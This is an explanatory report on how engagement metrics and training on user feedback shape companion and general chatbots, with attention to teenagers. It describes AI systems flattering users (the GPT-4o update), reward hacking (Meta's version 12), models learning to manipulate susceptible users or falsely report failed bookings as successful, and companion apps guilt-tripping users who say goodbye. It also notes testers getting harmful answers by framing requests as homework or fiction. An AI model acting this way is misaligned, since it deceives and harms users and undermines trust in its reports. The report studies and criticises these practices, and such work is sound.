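People rate advice before they have lived with its consequences. Sycophantic replies flatter the user or side with them at the expense of good advice. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), adults rated these replies about 9% higher in quality than other replies and placed more trust in the sycophantic model. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026), a position paper, argues that judgements made within a single session reward immediate comfort over results that take longer to appear.

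*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines ratings of real conversations in which Claude might have distorted a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average where users had apparently acted on Claude's value judgements or advice, and many expressed regret. However, it stayed above average where users had adopted distorted beliefs about reality. Asking users later may therefore reveal bad advice about a break-up but miss a false belief, because someone who still holds the belief sees no reason to complain.

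Task completion is a good measure for work with a clear end, such as fixing a spreadsheet. It is harder to apply to a conversation about loneliness, because a user who has found what she needed and one who has given up both stop typing. It can also mislead when the user is a student, since a 15-year-old whose chatbot writes her essay has completed the task but learned very little.

Later satisfaction comes closest to wellbeing, and social media companies have long tried to measure it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports their experience, as gathered at a workshop. Five of the seven platforms represented there asked users about individual posts, but the wording of the questions mattered a great deal. On five-point scales most people answered 4 or 5, and "worth your time" was too easy a standard to separate good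 posts from mediocre ones. Because few users answer surveys, companies train software to predict what the rest would have said. At one platform, the predictions typically correlated with people's real answers at only about 0.2.

Questions about life in general are even harder to use, because changes to what a platform shows people typically move wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD. By a standard calculation, a company would need about 6,300 survey answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD. A company with a hundred million users could collect that many, though most university researchers could not.

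Companies can learn more by combining measures. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing how long users say they had wanted to stay with how long they stayed. The student using version B would say ten minutes, though she stayed for forty. With version C, the two times would match, because each minute is worth slightly more to her than sleep. Only a comparison with version A would show what she was missing. A reminder to take a break provides a similar test. If many people leave as soon as they see it, impulse was probably keeping them there.

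### OpenAI's case for counting return visits

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025), OpenAI said that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks whether people return each day, week or month, reasoning that they come back to something useful. It argued that its goals match its users' goals because people whom ChatGPT helps will decide to subscribe "for the long haul". It also conceded that an update earlier that year had made the model too agreeable.

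The student's example supports the preference for visits over minutes. On the night before an exam, sleep is worth 2 units a minute to her instead of 1. Version A would still leave her 30 units better off, but version B would leave her 30 units worse off, so she would open A and avoid B. Bing's engineers later found something similar when they deliberately made search results worse. Sigerson and colleagues report that users put more effort into rephrasing their queries but gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Bing therefore weighs revenue against sessions per user, according to Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020).

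But the exam example works because the student has something better to do and makes a considered decision to open the app. Return visits are a poor test of quality among users who have little else in their lives. An isolated student, for example, might value the alternative at only half a unit a minute. She would then return to version B every night because it left her 30 units better off, even though version A would leave her 45 better off.

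People do not always make a considered decision to use an app. They can open it out of habit, and a notification can appeal to impulse, as can a reply that leaves them wanting more. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, describe a classifier at Meta that predicts whether a user will start a new session within six hours. They write that "engagement is not user welfare" and warn that such a return does not show whether the assistant was useful, since people also come back when it has failed them.

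Attachment is another reason people return to a chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment in which adults talked to versions of a model that had been adjusted internally to be more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Those who talked to the relationship-seeking versions became about 6 percentage points more interested in future AI companionship than those who talked to the relationship-avoiding ones. People who felt more distress at parting from the AI also reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship, though this is only a correlation, and the study measured intentions rather than actual visits. Returning out of attachment may be worthwhile, as it can be with a friend, but it does not prove that the chatbot is useful.

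The argument about subscriptions has the same weakness. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) points out that many companion platforms already make their money from subscriptions or paid extras, and that they sell the bond itself. On Character.AI, for example, subscribers paid for better memory as well as faster replies. A customer may keep paying because the chatbot helps her, or because cancelling would damage a relationship she cares about. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, quotes a user who could have rebuilt a character on another service but felt that it would not be the same companion. Such attachment makes switching harder, which weakens the threat of losing customers that should push companies from version B towards version A. OpenAI also no longer relies on subscriptions alone, since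 it began to show ads six months after the statement.

Wasting people's time may eventually reduce how much they use a product. When YouTube gave less prominence to "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. The experts at Sigerson's workshop thought such reversals were rare, however. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. This may mean that most changes that increase use are good for people, or that people do not leave over the bad ones. The tests do not show which explanation is right, because they compared early use with later use and did not measure wellbeing.

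### Weaker assumptions for minors

Payment is a weaker sign of benefit for teenagers than for adults. An adult subscriber who stops benefiting can cancel. Many teenagers use free plans, with nothing to cancel, and a parent who pays may not know what the conversations are like. A company also has a reason to hold back quality on its free plan. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of chatbot pricing, describes the central problem for a company with both ads and subscriptions as funding the service while still giving users a reason to pay for a higher tier.

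Classmates also influence which apps teenagers use. If half a class is sharing screenshots of the same character, a girl may install the app to keep up with the joke, so her use partly reflects what her classmates like. This probably affects which app she tries more than how long she stays up using it, since most people chat alone. She may also have few alternatives to a chatbot, because a 14-year-old usually can't go out on a school night.

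The revealed-preference argument also assumes that users who dislike a feature will turn it off. Cunningham and colleagues cite internal Meta documents, quoted in a lawsuit by Massachusetts, that show how much the default matters. Only 0.72% of users hid the number of likes when they had to opt in, but 35% left it hidden when that was the default. Those figures are not specific to teenagers, but other documents in the case reported that young users rarely changed their settings and found it "overwhelming" to adjust notifications. The model's reflective self must also predict how a session will go, which takes experience, and regain control from an impulsive self that is probably stronger at 13 than at 25.

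The hardest problem is that a young person's preferences are still forming. Kleinberg and colleagues measure benefit by what users want on reflection, and they treat those wants as fixed. A 13-year-old is still working out what she wants from a friend, and a companion chatbot that is always available and never disagrees may influence the answer. If she says at 18 that she is glad she spent time with it, she may be right, or the chatbot may have shaped the standard she uses to judge it.

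## How chatbots are trained on what users respond to

A company learns its 30-day retention a month after the conversations that affected it, and the figure combines the effects of thousands of replies. Engineers need a faster, more specific signal to train a chatbot, so they build a reward model, a second model that reads a conversation and a possible reply and predicts how much people will like the reply. The chatbot then learns to write replies that score well. What it learns depends on whose reactions the reward model was trained to predict.

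The fullest public description of this process comes from Meta. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, seven from before the public launch in July 2024 and eight from after it. The team's stated goal was to raise two measures of engagement, which it called breadth and depth.

### From a user's chat to the next version

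After the launch, work on each new version started with users' chats with earlier versions. Software removed conversations that failed privacy or safety checks, along with some near-duplicates. It also adjusted the mix so that no character supplied more than 3% of the sample and at least 10% were opening exchanges, because first impressions matter. The team also balanced short conversations against long ones, partly to retain its heaviest users.

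Trained annotators read a character's description, the conversation so far and two replies, and ranked the replies by how engaging they were. Suppose a user writes that her best friend has stopped answering her messages. One reply suggests ringing the friend to ask what is wrong. The other says that the friend doesn't deserve her and that the character would never ignore her. If annotators usually find the second reply more engaging, the chatbot will learn to write more like it, even though nobody intended it to criticise users' friends.

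The reward model turns these rankings into scores. It gives each reply a score *r*, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 73%. Training then compares this prediction with the annotator's choice, using

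loss = −ln(predicted chance of the choice the annotator made).

The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. The software adjusts the reward model to minimise the average loss over many thousands of pairs. The trained reward model is still a rough guide, because people disagree about what is engaging. In one of Meta's experiments, three annotators judged each pair, and the trained reward model picked their unanimous favourite 71% of the time, compared with 67% for an untrained one.

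Meta also trained classifiers on what users did. One predicted whether the user would write again within ten minutes, and others predicted a thumbs up, a thumbs down, a "love" reaction or written feedback. The team took a reply within ten minutes as a sign of satisfaction, although users would also reply if the chatbot asked a question that was hard to ignore.

These classifiers had faults that made them risky to train on directly. Users often gave a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the classifier learned to favour flattery. Users also tended to skip the thumbs up after a clarifying question and give it after the final answer, which taught the classifier to rate long answers above useful questions. Meta therefore kept only the classifiers for a quick reply and a thumbs up, and used them only to help select examples.

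In the selection method, called rejection sampling, a model writes several replies to a message from a real chat, and the reward model scores them. The highest-scoring reply goes into the training data if its score passes a threshold, and the chatbot learns to imitate it. Next, in reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes its own replies, the reward model scores them, and the software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from earlier versions.

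Meta's reinforcement learning optimised only the next reply, not the whole conversation. Training on messages sent to the latest version of the chatbot raised engagement depth by 10.6% compared with training on older messages. Meta therefore has a reason to keep collecting new conversations.

### Breadth, depth and the failure of version 12

Before a full release, Meta ran a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of users on the new version and 10% on the old. The two measures were

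breadth = average, over all users in the group, of days active ÷ days in the test

depth = total engagement ÷ number of users who were active at all.

Engagement in the second formula could be the number of messages sent. Suppose each group has four users.

| | Days active out of 7 | Breadth | Messages sent | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 7, 4, 3, 0 | 14/28 = 50% | 70, 30, 20, 0 | 120/3 = 40 |
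| New version | 7, 5, 4, 0 | 16/28 = 57% | 80, 34, 24, 0 | 138/3 = 46 |

Breadth has risen by 14% and depth by 15%. But depth would rise by 58% if the heaviest user in the first row sent 140 messages instead of 70 and nobody else changed. It would also rise, from 40 to 50, if the user who sent 20 messages never opened the app. A large gain in depth may therefore come from a few people who were already using the product heavily.

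The next table gives the results for four of the released versions. The win rate is how often the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old one's, listed first for messages from the public and then for messages from Meta's internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public | Win rate, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
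| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |

Version 12 is a clear case of Goodhart's law. It had the highest score on the public's messages, yet users did less with it than with its predecessor. The chatbot had learned to write replies that the reward model overrated. Nie and colleagues concluded that win rates should stay below 65%, and they write that later versions kept to this limit. But they also report a win rate of 68.1% for version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth of any version. The gap between version 12's two win rates looks like a better warning sign than a win rate above 65%.

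The team noticed the problem because engagement fell. If version 12 had raised engagement but left users worse off, it would have passed the same checks.

If all eight gains and losses in engagement depth since the launch had lasted and compounded, the average active user would have been about 74% more engaged. The actual growth from the model alone may have been smaller, since a week is too short to show whether a gain fades.

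### What Meta's paper leaves out

Nie and colleagues describe the product as centred on entertainment, social connections and wellbeing, but they report no wellbeing outcome. The A/B tests included no questionnaire on mood or loneliness and no measure of sleep, dependence or time with other people. The share of chatbot replies with a positive tone rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, but this does not measure how users felt.

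The paper also does not mention minors or age. It refers to "eligible users" without explaining who was eligible, so readers cannot tell whether its results apply to teenagers, adults or both. Its safety measures are general. Classifiers block unsafe messages and replies, people review doubtful characters, and each new model must pass an adversarial test before release. None of the reported measures of reply quality covers flattery or whether the character encourages users to depend on it. Meta may have studied these things without publishing the results, but the paper does not mention wellbeing as a factor in choosing which version to release.

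### Chai's earlier experiment

Smaller companies had already trained companion chatbots for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, which runs a companion app, built reward models from users' behaviour without paying annotators. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message and sent the one that the reward model scored highest. The company tested three such models for 30 days, giving each to a separate group of new users and giving another group a chatbot without one.

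| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These gains are relative, so 10% retention would rise to about 13% in the last row. Avoiding replies that users rejected hardly lengthened conversations, but it raised retention twice as much as keeping people talking did. A company that depends on subscriptions may therefore have more reason to avoid disappointing users than to prolong conversations. The experiment did not measure whether returning users were better off.

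### How a slight preference for agreement grows

Annotators can teach a chatbot to be sycophantic even if they have no interest in engagement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that training makes a chatbot endorse a user's false beliefs more often if endorsements are over-represented among the highest-scoring replies.

In the simplest version, every reply that agrees with the user scores *g* points more than every reply that corrects her. If *p* is the share of agreeing replies before training and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores, then

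share after training = p × e^(βg) / (p × e^(βg) + 1 − p).

Training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a chatbot's usual behaviour. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief 30% of the time before training, and raters prefer agreement in 55% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a *g* of 0.2. After training, the chatbot agrees 34% of the time if β is 1, 54% if β is 5, and 76% if β is 10.

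The effect almost vanishes if the chatbot hardly ever agrees with the false belief to begin with. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps of this kind were common and changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried. The remedy they derive is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward. Sycophancy is therefore a predictable result of training on preferences, but a company that looks for it can reduce it.

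### GPT-4o in OpenAI's own account

The best-known case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in May 2024 and kept as ChatGPT's default model until August 2025. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

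OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more detail. The update had made several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked useful alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In some cases the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

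The update scored well on standard evaluations before release, and users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but according to OpenAI the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and the company had no release test for it. Managers chose to go with the users' approval over the testers' impressions, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

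On Sunday 27 April the company changed the instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model. It promised to test future models for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B test results are good.

### GPT-4o in employees' accounts

Reports based on interviews with employees start earlier and give engagement a larger role. One is Schechner, Jin and Hagey's Wall Street Journal story *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (2025), which the blogger Low (2025) reproduced as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. People who had worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that ChatGPT showed users two answers and asked which they preferred, millions of times a day, and that the model learned from their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for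 "local user preference optimization".

Early versions trained heavily in this way hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. They did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. The number of daily ChatGPT users also jumped. One employee called the increase a "wow" bump, though the story gives no figure. Engineers kept using the comparisons in later updates, although some colleagues warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

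These comparisons differ from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI blamed for the April update. If the employees are right, the update strengthened a tendency that training on users' preferences had been building for about a year.

For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that by April 2025 the team behind ChatGPT was using the rate at which people returned each day or week as an important measure. Engineers tested several versions of the April update with users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

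The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and found it too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Three employees said this team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding, but people inside the company would still have identified the problem before the release.

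The two accounts also differ on the rollback. OpenAI said it had returned users to a version with more balanced behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, called GG and released in late March, was one of the updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. The company did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

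### The daily-user target and the model's retirement

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote to staff in October that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

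It is not publicly known whether ChatGPT reached that goal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that it missed a separate goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Schechner and colleagues report that in early December, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". OpenAI told Schechner and colleagues that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not carry too much weight, and that it balances that feedback with expert review.

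OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now offered the warmth GPT-4o's admirers had asked for and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. A Wall Street Journal story carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima cites people briefed on the decision, who said officials had told internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. Both explanations could be true, but by then OpenAI was losing little use by withdrawing the model.

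None of these accounts gives test results by age. They show how a product that many teenagers use came to flatter people, but not whether teenagers liked the flattery more than adults did or returned more often because of it.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Training on user feedback can produce a chatbot that behaves badly only with susceptible users, which is much harder to detect than sycophancy that affects everyone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on feedback from users simulated by other models. In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most gave good ratings for sensible advice, but a minority gave them when the chatbot encouraged the harmful act.

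When 2% of the users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and went on giving everyone else appropriate advice. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 1 and sensible advice 0, and everyone else does the reverse. Giving everyone sensible advice would get an average rating of 0.98, and encouraging everyone would get 0.02. Giving each group the reply it prefers would get 1.00, so training that maximises ratings favours a chatbot that can tell the groups apart.

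Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not distinguish this chatbot from the original model. Adding safety examples to the training data improved scores on these tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they were as much as three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. In a different task, however, a booking assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and with this filtering it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

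The researchers wrote the susceptible users' preferences into the simulation, and no real person took part. The experiment therefore shows what this kind of training can produce, not what any company's chatbot does. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about them. Meta's decision to rely mainly on annotators should reduce the risk, whatever the company's reasons.

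Personalisation could increase the risk of manipulation. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for training models on individuals' preferences, but concedes that such a model could tailor manipulation to a user's emotional vulnerabilities and gradually shift the user's preferences in commercially valuable directions. This is an argument, not an experimental result. In principle, a model could also learn to treat users differently if they mention homework or a bedtime, even if it is never told their ages.

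### Intended and unintended effects

Meta and Chai set out to raise engagement and said so in their papers. Neither paper suggests that the engineers wanted users to become dependent or lonely. The engineers assumed that people who talk more and come back more are enjoying themselves, and did not test whether those people were better off.

Sycophancy at OpenAI began as a side effect. The company's published rules for its models discouraged it, and managers withdrew the April 2025 update within days. But they had released the update despite their own testers' doubts because users liked it, and some staff had warned about the training method earlier. Since 2020, staff had also debated the risks of training chatbots to keep people coming back. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm to users from such training was "not only foreseeable,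 it was foreseen". The company was accepting a known kind of risk when it released the update, even if it misjudged how large the risk was.

The October target is weaker evidence of intent. A company can gain 5% more daily users by making its chatbot faster or more accurate, and reports of the memo don't mention a request for more flattery. But the target came with a complaint that the safer model was not connecting with users, which gave staff a reason to make ChatGPT warmer again.

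Commercial pressure can also reduce sycophancy. Meta did not train its chatbot directly on thumbs up because the chatbot could exploit that signal without becoming more engaging, and this spared users some flattery. OpenAI withdrew its April update after users mocked it. But this pressure works only on flattery that people notice and dislike. OpenAI restored the March version, which was also sycophantic by Altman's own account.

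## Product features that keep young users talking

Training shapes what a chatbot writes, but designers also choose the chatbot's character, what the app remembers, when it contacts users and which extras they can buy. These choices overlap with training, since a written instruction to play a jealous boyfriend can have much the same effect as training a model to act like one.

### Seven features and their purposes

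Many chatbots have a persona that claims to have feelings. Claypool (2026) gives examples in *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the US consumer group Public Citizen. Replika's website advertises a companion "who cares", and Ani, an animated character that xAI offers to paying subscribers, opens by calling the user "my favorite person". People can confide in such a persona and also look after it. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues that companions attract both attachment and caregiving, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. Knowing that the character is a program may not prevent this, because people may still respond to fluent language as if a mind had produced it (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*). In chat logs, claims of sentience are correlated with longer conversations,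 but this does not show that the claims make conversations longer.

A chatbot with memory can ask a user how yesterday's maths exam went. She doesn't have to explain herself again, as she would with a rival service, so it becomes harder to leave. Jo and colleagues (2024) studied a telephone chatbot that checks on socially isolated adults in South Korea. They found that memory encouraged people to disclose more about their health, though this is an effect on openness rather than on hours of use.

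Some chatbots message users first to restart a conversation. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Meta was training chatbot characters to send a follow-up message within 14 days of a chat if the user had sent at least five messages, and to stop if the user did not reply. The training guidelines listed retention as one of the goals. The report did not cover the effect on return visits, which an A/B test could easily measure.

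A follow-up question may clarify what the user needs or help teach her, as in ChatGPT's Study mode. It may also keep a finished conversation going by giving her something to answer. Meta's classifier for quick replies could not distinguish between these uses.

Streaks count the days in a row someone has used an app, and some apps also give coins or points for logging in. Both are meant to bring users back every day, even briefly. Silverman and Barasch (2023) found in experiments on other activities that people were more likely to continue when they saw an unbroken streak than a broken one. Random prizes, which video games sell as loot boxes, are a related device.

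Paid boosts remove limits in the free version. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) in the state's lawsuit against Character.AI lists "Turbo Mode", "Super Swipes" and expanded memory among the subscription's benefits. Subscribers could also skip the queue when the service was busy. The company's accounts do not show whether paying made subscribers talk longer.

Romantic role-play can build attachment and sell subscriptions. According to Claypool, Lovey-Dovey earned more than any other companion product in 2025. It advertises "exciting romantic chats", and Google's app store rates it as suitable for teenagers. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes an earlier study by De Freitas, which found that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion. In chat logs, flirting is also associated with longer conversations,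 but again it is unclear which causes which.

### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

The evidence about the end of a conversation is much better. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to a program. In three sets of chats, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell. The share rose with the number of messages and passed 50% among the most engaged users.

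The researchers audited six companion apps, collecting 200 replies to a goodbye from each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion before saying that it was leaving. Two of the researchers judged each reply, counting it as manipulative if it made the user feel that it was too soon to leave, hinted at something the user would miss, implied that the companion would suffer, pressed for an answer, ignored the goodbye, or described physically holding the user back.

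| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31.2%. Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave, and it was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras. Each companion had exchanged only four messages with the user before the goodbye, so its reply did not depend on a long relationship.

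The commercial explanation is incomplete. Chai had the lowest share among the other five apps, though the company had openly trained its chatbot for engagement. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers randomly picked popular characters, whose creators may have written some of them to be possessive. De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the replies came from training, instructions or neither, or whether the companies knew about them.

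### What the goodbye messages did to adults

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 1,161 American adults with an average age of 42. Each talked for 15 minutes to a companion built on GPT-4 and then said goodbye. The software randomly chose one of six replies, five of them taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table's last column gives their average ratings out of 100. The second-to-last column covers only people in the first experiment who wrote back after a manipulative reply.

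| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages | Hostile reactions | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | – | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 4% | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 33% | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 11% | 60 |
| Asks if she is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 6% | 48 |
| Says it exists only for her | 42 | 0.9 | 21% | 70 |

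All five manipulative replies prolonged the chat. The hook, which promised one more thing, worked best. It kept people chatting about one standard deviation longer than the neutral farewell did, adding 82 seconds and between three and four messages. The paper describes the increase in messages as up to fourteenfold, a ratio that is so large because people who received the neutral farewell sent almost none.

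Curiosity explained the effect of the hook, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five replies, though not the extra time. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. A message telling a chatbot that it is being creepy adds to the app's message count just as a delighted user's message does. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of participants were polite about it.

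Another experiment with 1,160 adults found that the hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Enjoyment was about the same with the hook as with a neutral farewell.

Compared with a neutral reply, the clingy messages raised people's intention to quit, by 28 points for the arm-grabbing reply and 24 points for the claim to exist only for the user. The hook did not raise it. A company that tested all five messages and kept those that raised use without driving customers away would keep the hook and drop the messages people find repellent. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that suspicion of manipulative intent weakened the effect of curiosity, so people who notice the manipulation are partly protected.

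The extra time has almost no direct value to a company. At a computing cost of roughly 3 cents an hour, a figure from Character.AI's accounts, 82 seconds of chat cost less than a tenth of a cent and earn even less from ads. The tactic pays only if it brings people back on later days, which these experiments did not measure. A stated intention to quit is also weaker evidence than an actual cancellation.

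Nobody under 18 took part in the experiments. The participants were paid volunteers who had just started talking to the chatbot, so the results cannot show how a 15-year-old would respond to a companion she has talked to for months. Guilt had no effect on these adults but might affect her. De Freitas and colleagues call adolescents a priority for future research.

### Researchers posing as teenagers

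Testers have opened accounts in the names of invented teenagers instead of experimenting on minors. Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation tested Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companions, and Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) announced the results in April 2025. Of these companions, only Character.AI officially admitted teenagers. According to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), Character.AI refused many sexual prompts from teenage accounts, but some testers found that those limits seemed to disappear in voice mode, even when the user had said she was 14.

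Youth AI Safety Institute's *Social AI Companions* reports that AI characters often claimed to be real, to have feelings, and to eat or sleep. When testers said their friends were worried about how much they used the app, the companions discouraged them from listening. Such replies encourage users to keep talking to the chatbot despite other people's concerns, whether or not anyone designed them to.

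These tests are limited because the testers were looking for failures, and their reports give examples rather than the share of ordinary chats that go wrong. In *Testimony of Robbie Torney*, Torney (2025) told the US Senate that the risks tested included self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, dangerous advice and mental health crises. Most of these risks concern what a chatbot says rather than how long it keeps a teenager talking.

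Meta's case suggests that some failures were a matter of policy. Steyer (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal test in which Meta's chatbot began sexual role-play with a user who said she was a 14-year-old girl. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on acceptable chatbot behaviour. It allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, though not to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the examples erroneous, and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected the company's emphasis on engagement. However, the rules covered what chatbots were permitted to do, and do not show that Meta instructed them to flirt with children.

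### Repeat tests in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Common Sense Media published results from tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, again using teenage accounts. Responses to suicidal thoughts had improved significantly, but the chatbots still missed warning signs of conditions such as eating disorders and psychosis.

The best comparison over time is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026. Its testers tried ChatGPT with teenage accounts in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of account after OpenAI introduced protections for 13- to 17-year-olds on 18 August. They used more than 4,000 prompts in all. After the change, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, as OpenAI had promised. But it still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it like a person, although OpenAI's rules for users under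 18 forbid the model to imply that it has feelings. Maxwell (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens’ Safety Guardrails Fail to Flag Crises or Limit Engagement*, adds that it still encouraged them to keep chatting. Some results were worse than before the launch, and ChatGPT now failed to refer users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it.

Repeating the same prompts makes this more informative than a single audit, though other changes to ChatGPT in the same weeks could also have affected the results. The institute is part of Common Sense Media and gets some of its funding from companies whose products it tests.

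Another test from October 2026 suggests that conversation length matters for safety. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group, asked ChatGPT 30 questions about dangerous subjects from each of four accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The group judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful. Researchers then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the other 71 conversations, often by calling the request homework or fiction, and got harmful answers in 49 of them. They were deliberately trying to get harmful answers, so the figures do not describe ordinary long chats. OpenAI objected that testers do not apply this method consistently across AI products.

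AI toys bring talking personas to children too young to read a disclaimer. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of toys sold for children aged 3 to 12. FoloToy's bear Kumma told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics, and the company temporarily stopped selling it. Some toys acted dismayed when a tester said it was time to leave, much as the companion apps did in De Freitas's audit. Common Sense Media has warned parents against AI toy companions. PIRG's testers were looking for failures, so their results do not show how often failures occur in ordinary play.

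### Telling useful features from manipulative ones

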